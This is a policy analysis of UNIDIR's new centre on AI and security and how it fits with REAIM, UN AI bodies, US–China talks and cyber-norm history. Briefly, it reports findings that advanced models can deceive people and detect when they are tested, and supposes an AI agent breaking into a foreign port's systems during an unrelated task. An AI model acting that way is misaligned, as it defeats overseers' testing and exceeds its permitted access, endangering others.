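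The voting record suggests that most treaty supporters do not see the two as rivals. Nine of the 21 main co-sponsors of the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, including Austria, Brazil, Ireland and the Philippines, also co-sponsored the resolution on military AI. The Netherlands sponsored the military AI resolution while its ambassador chaired the CCW group of experts. Poland and Türkiye are closer to what a critic would fear, because they co-sponsored the military AI resolution but abstained on autonomous weapons, although they may have had other reasons.

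Russia, Israel and the United States voted against both resolutions in 2025, so they were not using one as a substitute for the other. Their opposition and the consensus rule stalled the treaty in November, and ending the broader talks would not have removed either obstacle.

According to UNIDIR's 2025 road map, a separate forum for the broader questions would help negotiations on autonomous weapons. This answer is partly persuasive. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, has herself warned about "AI in the targeting cycle", which a treaty on autonomous weapons might not fully cover.

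The separation between the two sets of talks depends on governments. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia told the First Committee that the CCW group was also the "optimal platform" for key issues of military AI. Moving the wider debate there would give every CCW party a veto over it and use up meeting days that the experts need for autonomous weapons. UNIDIR could help prevent this by keeping its advice to the CCW group narrow and taking its work on decision support to the structured dialogue.

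## How does the centre fit with the AI forums outside UN disarmament?

Governments also discuss AI in forums outside the authority of the First Committee and the CCW. UNIDIR has advised the hosts of the REAIM summits for years, but it does not take part in the talks between the United States and China. The UN has two new bodies on AI, and the General Assembly has excluded military uses from the work of both.

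| Forum | Convener | Participants | Output so far | Way in for UNIDIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits | A different host government each time | Governments, companies, researchers, civil society | Three non-binding documents | Advises hosts and runs consultations |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN General Assembly | Governments, companies, researchers, civil society | First meeting, July 2026 | Civilian topics only |
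| Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly | 40 experts | Warning of catastrophic risks, June 2026 | Informal advice on civilian AI |
| US–China talks | The two governments | Their leaders and officials | Plan for an incident channel | None, except through outside experts |
| African Hub | University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance | Mostly researchers | Three-year work plan | No announced link |

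### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña on 4–5 February 2026. Each summit produced a non-binding document that governments could endorse. REAIM is separate from the AI safety summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023, although Seoul hosted one of each in 2024.

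RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, compares the support for the three documents. The table uses a later count for A Coruña:

| Summit | Document | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
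| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Some press reports differ from the RSIS account of China's position. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters story, says China stayed out of both earlier documents. The RSIS account is probably more reliable because it gives each country's position at each summit.

On the closing day in A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the document. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. Support therefore fell less than it first appeared to. But about two-thirds of the 45 are European, and only four are African. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the list.

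*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported from the summit that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. Spain's list of endorsements gives this some support. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, all NATO members that rely heavily on American protection, co-sponsored the 2025 General Assembly resolution on military AI but are not on the list. However, Finland and Romania are in much the same position, and both endorsed the document.

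The American refusal was less surprising, because under President Trump the United States had voted against the General Assembly's second resolution two months before A Coruña. It had endorsed the first two documents under President Biden and launched its own declaration on responsible military AI in November 2023.

*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) is more practical than a general statement of principles. It asks armed forces to keep audit trails, certify systems for the particular uses they have tested, and appoint an official responsible for AI. One paragraph asks that decision-support systems "support, not replace" human judgment, and lists training and fatigue among the factors in deciding how much human involvement is enough. Just over three weeks later, US forces began using the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran at a pace that made fatigue an obvious concern. A US endorsement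 would not have prevented this, but it would have let other governments ask Washington how it was applying the paragraph.

The 2023 summit set up an independent Global Commission on REAIM, which published its report in September 2025. According to RSIS, the A Coruña document includes two of the commission's five core recommendations but omits a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue mechanism and a central network of experts. RSIS suggests that governments were wary of paying for new international platforms.

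Four months later, UNIDIR launched a centre that offers something close to the permanent dialogue and the expert network. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since UNIDIR had contributed expertise to the commission. But governments would have had some responsibility for using and funding a mechanism they had created together, whereas UNIDIR has to persuade them to use and fund its centre.

REAIM is still the forum where the institute has most influence. UNIDIR says it began advising the Dutch, South Korean and Spanish hosts well before 2023. It also designed and ran REAIM's regional consultations in 2025, including one that Kenya hosted for Africa. Through these consultations, officials who never attend a summit can get their concerns into the preparations. In A Coruña, UNIDIR presented the Industry Framework and published *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a report on the consultations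 that covers procurement, incident response and crisis management.

The same report sets out governments' views on REAIM's first three years and recommends what should come next. UNIDIR knows the subject well, but it advises the hosts, so it is not the most independent judge of whether the summits are worth continuing.

The third REAIM summit ended without any sign of a fourth, RSIS noted, and it argued that another meeting should concentrate on carrying out commitments rather than producing another document. Geiss told the summit that REAIM was at an "inflection point" and that the growth of UN talks called for coherence. If no government offers to host again, the centre will lose its easiest way of putting research in front of ministers. Much of REAIM's work could move to the General Assembly's structured dialogue, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor that process too. RSIS therefore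 rejects the idea that the UN talks drew support away from REAIM. The UN talks have also kept much wider support, though voting for more discussion is easier than endorsing a list of actions.

### The UN's civilian AI bodies

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts who assess existing research and report once a year. Governments agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly set their rules without a vote in August 2025.

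Those rules, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), confine the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". Governments tightened this wording during the negotiations. The UN's June 2025 draft of *Terms of Reference and Modalities* applied the exclusion only to the resolution itself, and the next draft, dated 17 July, extended it to everything the two bodies do. A Panel study of targeting software would break this rule.

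The exclusion is less clear for technology with both military and civilian uses. It appears in the resolution's preamble, does not define "military purposes", and does not mention peace and security in general. The Panel can therefore study a general-purpose model that an army also uses. At the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said tests had shown that the most advanced models can deceive people and recognise when someone is testing them. He was speaking about AI in general, but defence ministries have good reason to worry that a system could behave well during acceptance tests and differently once in use.

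Guterres went beyond civilian uses of AI. According to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), he told the Dialogue that the world needed far-reaching controls as chips designed for civilian use moved to the battlefield. The resolution does not stop a Secretary-General from raising autonomous weapons in a speech, but it means governments could not use the Dialogue to follow up. When Guterres called for humans to make every high-stakes decision, his examples came from justice, healthcare and policing.

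The separation allows governments that would refuse to discuss their armies to take part in conversations about testing or children's safety. But it also means that officials may work on the same technical problem in two places without learning from each other. The European Union has started to mix the two subjects. As Bruun and colleagues point out, its October 2025 strategy for increasing the use of AI made defence one of 11 priority sectors, a departure from its usual practice.

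UNIDIR staff cannot join the Panel, because the resolution bars employees of the UN system. But the Panel may consult outside experts informally, and some of the centre's subjects, such as disinformation, are not military. The resolution also encourages UN bodies to use the Panel's findings in their training and advice. UNIDIR could include a finding about deceptive models in its guidance for defence ministries without asking the Panel to address defence.

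The Panel's rules on conflicts of interest would be worth copying for the centre's advisory council. They require candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and to keep their disclosures up to date.

The Dialogue has the same problem with the United States as the disarmament talks do. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025) describes the opening event in New York on 25 September 2025, which the United States did not attend. A day earlier, in a Security Council debate on AI, the United States had rejected the initiative, arguing that centralised control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments.

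The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will then try to agree with governments on priorities for AI governance, ahead of a review in which the General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies. The best time for UNIDIR to contribute its civilian research is therefore before the May meeting.

### Talks between the United States and China

Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States on 23–25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, which include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced the same two measures but called the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

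Neither announcement of the dialogue mentions military AI. China listed a planned agreement between the two armed forces on crisis communication as a separate item. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the Chinese statement gave few details. China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first AI discussion took place earlier that month as part of trade talks.

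An incident channel could still prevent a military crisis. Suppose an AI agent from an American company breaks into a Chinese port's computers while carrying out a task nobody meant to be hostile. A quick message from Washington might persuade Beijing that this was an accident and not the start of an attack. This would require someone on duty at both ends, and each side would have to know what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was not clear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

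Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne carried the Reuters report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent described the agreement in an interview, not in a joint statement with China. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's account is good evidence of what the American side thinks the leaders agreed, but weaker evidence that China has accepted a particular limit.

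Even as Bessent described it, the limit is loose. He also said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. A president who orders an air campaign meets that condition even if software then picks every target, and so does an officer who launches a hundred autonomous drones. The CCW group has spent years discussing what a human must know and be able to do before a particular attack, and Bessent did not address that in his remarks.

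An understanding between the two leading AI powers may still matter more than a detailed document that neither has endorsed. If the two countries put it in writing, other governments could ask what "involved" means and whether it covers nuclear early warning. Those governments should not expect the two countries to welcome a wider negotiation. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

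UNIDIR has no announced role in these talks, and the two governments have little reason to give it one. Its closest connection is the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which takes part in RAISE. The Tsinghua centre holds "Track 2" meetings on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. These are unofficial meetings between experts who cannot commit their governments but may brief them afterwards. UNIDIR's researchers met the Tsinghua group in A Coruña and discussed confidence-building measures and further cooperation. UNIDIR's research could reach officials in Beijing or Washington this way, though UNIDIR would have no way of knowing whether anyone used it.

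### The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security

The African Hub has almost the same name as UNIDIR's centre and is about nine months older. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched it on 28 September 2025, according to the university's account of the event, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025). The hub is one of 13 research labs in the international AI for Development programme. Officials from Britain's technology department and Canada's International Development Research Centre spoke at the launch.

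In its first three years the hub plans to do research, train people and influence policy. Its work on peace and security is mostly civilian. Jonathan Shock, who leads the university's AI initiative, named disinformation during elections, surveillance and effects on jobs as urgent subjects. He thought these had received too little attention in AI safety work compared with threats to human survival. The priorities he described did not include targeting software or autonomous weapons.

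The hub and UNIDIR's centre overlap on disinformation and share a concern about data. Shock said that AI systems from elsewhere often work badly in Africa because the continent's data is so diverse. UNIDIR's 2025 road map warns armies about the same problem. For example, if an African army buys foreign software to sort intercepted radio messages, it may be reliable in English but poor in Hausa. Chinasa Okolo, who gave the main speech at the launch, called for testing AI in many languages, which would help that army as much as it would help a hospital.

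Julius does not mention UNIDIR, whose African contacts are mainly with governments, especially Kenya's. A partnership would give UNIDIR access to engineers who know the languages and the data, and give the hub a way to reach defence ministries. The hub might reasonably hesitate, because some of its civilian partners may not want their work to help armies.

### How one study might travel

Several of these forums could use findings from the centre on how well people supervise AI. In a hypothetical example, the centre tests officers who supervise an AI agent and finds that they catch most of its mistakes in the first hour of a shift but few after the sixth.

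A future REAIM host could use the study of officers almost unchanged. *Pathways to Action* already mentions fatigue, so governments might agree to recommend a maximum shift length. The Scientific Panel could not assess a study of officers, but it could consider whether people who supervise AI in hospitals or power stations are affected in the same way, if UNIDIR or someone else had tested them. In the US–China talks, UNIDIR could only hope that a researcher from Tsinghua or Brookings mentioned the result to an official. The African Hub might repeat the experiment with people who use the software in their second language, who could find mistakes harder to spot.

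Each forum would need a different version of the study, and the centre has a team of eight. Geiss's appeal in A Coruña for coherence was partly about making good use of limited resources, which applies to UNIDIR as well as to governments. UNIDIR could save effort by publishing the data and methods with the first version, so that researchers elsewhere could adapt the work for forums it cannot enter.

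## Does the centre fill a gap, and can it change what governments do?

UNIDIR justifies the centre by claiming that nobody else covers AI and security as a whole. It also assumes that research and dialogue can influence governments that refuse binding rules. The claim is mostly right, although there are already plenty of meetings. Governments lack help in using those meetings and links between them. The history of cyber security gives the assumption some support. Governments that could not agree on a treaty did agree on voluntary norms, but this took 11 years and did not end state cyber operations.

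### UNIDIR's argument, premise by premise

On the centre's page, UNIDIR argues roughly as follows:

1. Efforts to govern AI in peace and security are fragmented, and uneven across regions and policy fields.
2. No single forum covers the subject comprehensively and continuously.
3. A permanent, neutral centre can provide that coverage.
4. It can do this without duplicating existing initiatives.

The argument also depends on a premise that UNIDIR mostly takes for granted, which is that fragmentation does harm.

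There is good evidence that the work is fragmented. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, described the existing norms as a "crowded landscape". Afina and Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that initiatives on military AI were "mushrooming". A year later, in UNIDIR's launch interview, Persi Paoli, who co-wrote that paper, said that relatively few AI initiatives deal with international peace and security. Both statements can be true, because there are far more initiatives on civilian AI. But if initiatives on military AI are already mushrooming, a new one must do something the others don't to be useful.

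The complaint about unevenness is stronger, since so few states sent the Secretary-General their views on military AI in 2025.

No single forum works continuously on all the security issues AI raises. The CCW group works steadily but only on lethal autonomous weapons, REAIM covers all of military AI but meets for only two days at a time, and the UN's Global Dialogue excludes military AI. The structured dialogue that the First Committee approved in October may narrow the gap for military AI, but probably not for disinformation or for chatbots that help someone make a biological weapon. Still, few large subjects have a single forum, so the lack of one is not a problem in itself.

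The number of meetings is a burden on small delegations. The main meetings on AI and security took up 24 scheduled days in 2026, not counting the First Committee's weeks in New York: ten for the CCW group, five for the Review Conference, three for the informal exchanges, and two each for REAIM, the Global Dialogue and UNIDIR's own conference. A mission with two disarmament diplomats, who also cover nuclear weapons and landmines, cannot prepare properly for all of them.

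Another drawback is inconsistency. The CCW group and the structured dialogue will probably both discuss what human control means. If they reach different answers, an army could face one standard for an autonomous drone and another for the software that directs its searches.

Help for developing countries is the most convincing of the ways UNIDIR says the centre will complement other work. A ministry with few specialists gains more from the strategy guidelines, the policy portal or a training course than from another conference. Continuity is also valuable, as long as donors keep paying for it.

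The centre's research is less distinctive, because SIPRI and the GCSP study many of the same subjects. This overlap may still be useful, since one institute may notice what another missed. It is less clear why UNIDIR itself needs both RAISE and the Forum.

### The case for many forums

Some fragmentation may be useful. Bruun and colleagues describe AI's effect on peace and security as "a multifaceted issue that requires a multifaceted response". Nuclear early warning involves the most secret systems of nine countries, while buying decision-support software concerns almost every defence ministry. People who understand one of these subjects often know little about the other.

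Separate forums also make it harder for one government to stop all progress. If all discussion of military AI had stayed in the CCW, Russia or the United States could have blocked any result. Instead, the Netherlands started REAIM outside the UN and did not invite Russia. Persi Paoli and colleagues at UNIDIR credit initiatives outside the UN with helping to prompt the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, so by their account fragmentation helped to start the UN process that the institute now wants to support.

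The drawback is that governments can favour the forum where they will face the fewest demands. Russia has preferred the CCW and the UN Disarmament Commission, where it can block a decision.

Like the people who defend having many forums, Geiss does not want a single framework and would keep the existing meetings. But UNIDIR thinks somebody should have the job of connecting those meetings.

### A single forum for governments

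Vestner and Cleobury (2026), two specialists at the GCSP, made a more ambitious proposal in July 2026. They recommend an open-ended working group, a type of UN body that any member state can join, to study specific aspects of armed forces' use of AI and produce recommendations. Their article, *AI in the Military Domain*, which Just Security published first, reports that most states at the June exchanges wanted a new UN process and that many saw a working group as the obvious choice.

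Vestner and Cleobury think the current mix of talks scatters effort and could make the subject lose momentum. They hope a working group would become the "center of gravity", though they do not expect the other forums to close. They also warn of "process fatigue", because UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space have already filled much of the calendar. Their proposal would make this worse at first unless governments gave something else up.

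The First Committee had to vote in October, before the CCW parties decided in November whether their expert group would continue. Governments could either start a new process before knowing the CCW outcome or lose time by waiting. They approved the structured dialogue in October and kept the CCW group going in November. RSIS had raised doubts in February about whether there would be another REAIM summit, but Kenya announced in June that it would host a fourth in Nairobi in April 2027. Governments therefore added a forum without closing any, which is close to the overlap that Vestner and Cleobury warned about.

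They suggest that the United States and Russia might be more willing to join a working group that needed consensus for any outcome. That is probably true, but the same rule has held up the CCW for years. With majority voting, the group could reach conclusions that the countries with the most advanced systems would ignore.

Russia told the June meeting that it did not object to a dialogue that was inclusive, worked by consensus and involved all the big powers. The United States had stayed away, which Russia could use as a reason to withhold its support. Russia again proposed the Disarmament Commission as the venue, although the commission had not met formally that year because the United States opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies.

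Vestner and Cleobury argue that a forum is universal if every state can join, even if some don't. This is a fair test of the forum's legitimacy, but being open to every state does not help governments learn how the armies of absent states use AI.

They say UNIDIR's centre "cannot substitute for an intergovernmental process", but can provide a stable home for discussion before and after governments create one. This seems right, because a working group could adopt recommendations on behalf of governments and UNIDIR cannot. UNIDIR could, however, show a draft to engineers before delegates debate it. The centre therefore fills a gap in preparation and support, but governments still have to make the decisions.

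### Is it the first such forum?

REAIM is older than the Forum, so the Associated Press was wrong to say, in a story carried by ABC News, that the Forum would be the first international one on military AI. According to Global Issues, Geiss made a narrower claim, that the Forum would be the first and only one of its kind within the UN system.

Even the narrower claim needs qualifying, because companies and academics could already join governments at UNODA's informal exchanges in June. UNIDIR's own RAISE, which includes industry and civil society, is an earlier example. It first met at the Bellagio Center in March 2024, according to UNIDIR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024). That meeting focused on military AI, reviewed how people were using it and chose priorities for guidance.

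Geiss's claim is true only if "such" means a standing forum that any committed organisation may ask to join. Neither the exchanges nor RAISE is a forum of that kind.

The same Associated Press story called the centre the UN's first permanent platform on AI, peace and security. That claim is easier to defend, because the CCW group deals with only one class of weapon and its mandate ends in 2028.

Global Issues also reported that the Forum would focus on the Industry Framework, the lexicon and the misuse of AI by armed groups. If so, the Forum has a clearer purpose than the Associated Press suggested, since members would have drafts to discuss.

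### What happened in cyber security

Cyber security is a good test of what talks can achieve without binding rules, because governments have discussed it at the UN for more than 20 years but have never agreed on a treaty about how states should behave. The table draws mainly on WiredGov's *UN Norms*, a commentary on the history of the talks, and Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*.

| Stage | Result |
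|---|---|
| First expert group, 2004 | No consensus, because of US opposition |
| Second group, 2009–10 | A short programme to develop norms, confidence-building measures and capacity-building |
| 2013 group | More detail on the same subjects |
| 2015 group | 11 voluntary norms, for example on protecting critical infrastructure |
| Working groups open to all states | All UN members reaffirm the norms; governments create a directory of contact points |
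| Final report of the last working group, 2025 | A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism |

The United States blocked the first group but joined the consensus in the second, so a government that refuses at first can later agree if the talks continue. However, it had elected a new president in between, which may have influenced its decision more than any research paper did.

UNIDIR has held a Cyber Stability Conference since 2012, according to its *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits*. Diplomats could therefore discuss the subject with outside experts while the 2013 and 2015 groups were working, but the members of those groups made the agreements. WiredGov credits a South African expert, not an institute, with insisting on capacity-building in the second group.

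UNIDIR's contribution is easier to identify after states reach an agreement than before. UNIDIR's *Advancing cyber stability in an interdependent world* (2026) lists policy tools and capacity-building among the institute's methods. The institute runs a portal of national cyber policies and a training course on cyber norms and international law. UNIDIR's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026) reports that only 37 states have published positions on how that law applies in cyberspace, and the institute helps others write theirs. In July 2026 UNIDIR listed a pre-launch event for Mauritius's position and reported work with Thailand on putting the norms into practice.

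Governments had to agree to the contact directory and the Global Mechanism, so UNIDIR cannot claim either as its own achievement. Others had also called for a permanent body. The foundation ICT4Peace had earlier proposed a UN committee on cyber security with its own secretariat, according to Meyer (2026), one of its senior advisers. UNIDIR now organises side events around the mechanism, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as a permanent and open forum for state-led discussions.

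Regional organisations have done some of the follow-up themselves. interface's *How the EU Implements the UN Cyber Norms* notes that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations has published a checklist for carrying out the norms and that the African Union is preparing guidelines.

It is much less clear that any of this has changed what states do to each other. The working group's final report acknowledges that "a number of States are developing ICT capabilities for military purposes", and ICT4Peace (2026) observes that governments are reluctant to discuss their own operations. Governments can also sign up to a measure without using it, for instance by entering a name in the contact directory but not answering the phone during an attack. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) examines signing up and use separately.

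WiredGov calls the 2015 norms the "high-water mark" of the negotiations. They came 11 years after the first group, and the decision to create a permanent forum took another ten. Governments took up military AI in the General Assembly in 2024, so if agreeing on norms again took 11 years, they would do so in about 2035. AI is developing much faster than that, as the quick rise of AI agents on UNIDIR's research agenda suggests.

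### Carrying the cyber norms over to military AI

On 18 September 2026, UNIDIR published *From Cyberspace to AI*, a study of what governments can learn about military AI from the cyber talks. It highlights areas of convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence-building.

Confidence-building is probably the easiest part to transfer. If faulty navigation software sent a surveillance drone across a border, its owner could use a directory of military contacts to explain the error before the neighbouring country retaliated. Governments could set up such a directory without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is.

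Cooperation over flaws in AI models is harder. The cyber norms encourage states to report software vulnerabilities responsibly, and a government that discovers how to fool a widely used image-recognition model could likewise warn other armies. But it might instead keep the method secret to use in a future war.

The comparison with cyber norms is weakest where nobody outside an army can see the problem. Many of those norms cover what one state does to another, such as damaging its power grid. The victim knows it has lost power, even if it cannot prove who is responsible. When officers approve machine-generated targets too quickly, usually only their own side knows how long they took. A norm on review time would therefore be much harder to monitor than one on power grids.

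The cyber norms also deal mainly with peacetime, while many of the hardest questions about military AI arise in war and under humanitarian law. Governments also disagree about how that law applies to cyber operations. Another UNIDIR study, from July 2026, covers the consequences of states interpreting "attack" and "data" differently.

Sweijs and Romansky identify several obstacles to norms for military AI. The inputs are hard to control, many different actors are involved over a system's life, military uses are hard to identify, and governments see AI as crucial to competitive advantage. Cyber security shares most of these difficulties, since malicious code is easy to copy and private companies own many of the networks. Progress is therefore likely to be slow in both fields. Competition may be worse in AI, though, because armed forces hope to use it for almost everything they do.

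The cyber framework may not cover AI even within cyber security. In *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits*, UNIDIR points out that governing the link between AI and cyber security does not fit clearly into the framework's five parts, and says the problem needs further discussion, including in the Global Mechanism. Under one norm, for example, states should not knowingly allow attacks from their territory. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign network while carrying out another task, it is unclear whether the state that launched it knew enough to have broken the norm.

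### Geiss's lecture in Beijing

On 30 June 2026, less than two weeks after the launch, Geiss told an audience at Tsinghua University that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current political climate. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reported that Geiss wanted governments and industry to turn to pragmatic dialogue instead. His call in October for a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, reported by Anadolu Ajansı, is consistent with this view because such an agreement would cover only a small part of military AI.

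He also said that countries broadly agree that humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, that humans must keep control over the use of force, and that AI should stay out of nuclear command and control. His list is a reasonable starting point for discussion, but it overstates how much governments agree, given Iran's doubts about the law, the American position on human control and the votes against the General Assembly's nuclear resolution.

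His most specific idea was a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. They might set one at weapons that can add new kinds of targets to their own lists. The United States and China could then promise not to field such weapons while they discussed the risks. Each would want to check that the other was keeping its promise, which would be harder than counting missiles because an inspector cannot tell from the outside what a drone's software can do. The choice of scientists would also affect where the thresholds were set.

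Geiss said he wished the United States and China would address the issue. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army who spoke at the same event, thought the two countries should lead in making rules and not wait for Europe. His view has some logic. Horowitz and Kahn had noted in February, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, that both countries appeared increasingly detached from REAIM, so a forum that includes everyone else may not reach them.

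The incident channel that the two governments announced in September is not a moratorium, and neither is the understanding that Bessent described in November. No public evidence connects either of them to the lecture. UNIDIR cannot claim influence just because something it favoured happened after the lecture.

### How to recognise influence

The same caution applies to the rest of the centre's work, because many governments and campaigners want similar things. The most useful evidence would be specific enough to rule out other explanations:

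| Where to look | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| National strategies | A government cites the guidelines when it changes a rule or rejects a product | A strategy lists the guidelines among its sources |
| UN texts | A resolution adopts a definition that first appeared in the lexicon | A resolution calls for "responsible" AI |
| Contracts | An army requires a test taken from the Industry Framework | A company announces that it has joined the Forum |
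| Small states | A government publishes its first position after working with UNIDIR | More delegates attend the conference |

The General Assembly used the phrase "responsible application" in its 2024 resolution, before the centre existed, so finding the phrase in later resolutions does not show that the centre influenced them. An unusual definition that appeared first in a UNIDIR paper, then in a government's proposal, and then in a resolution would be much better evidence. Researchers could check for this by comparing successive drafts.

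The influence of the national strategy guidelines that UNIDIR published in October should be easier to trace. The institute could ask each government what it had planned before it read them. UNIDIR's cyber work offers a model, because officials in Mauritius could say which parts of their government's written position they changed after talking to the institute.

UNIDIR has also begun to measure changes in opinion. UNIDIR (2026) recorded the shared understandings, possible tensions and unresolved questions at its 2025 conference, partly as a baseline for the 2026 one. Comparing the two conferences could show whether participants' views had moved closer together, but different people attend each year, so a friendlier audience could be mistaken for progress. Comparing what the same governments write over several years would be more reliable.

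Some of these signs, such as borrowing a definition or sending a diplomat to the Forum, require no sacrifice from a government. It would be stronger evidence of UNIDIR's influence if an army that had resisted binding rules gave its officers longer to check each target, even though they could then strike fewer, and its lawyers cited UNIDIR's advice as a reason. The army might well keep such a change secret, so UNIDIR could be unable to prove its greatest influence.
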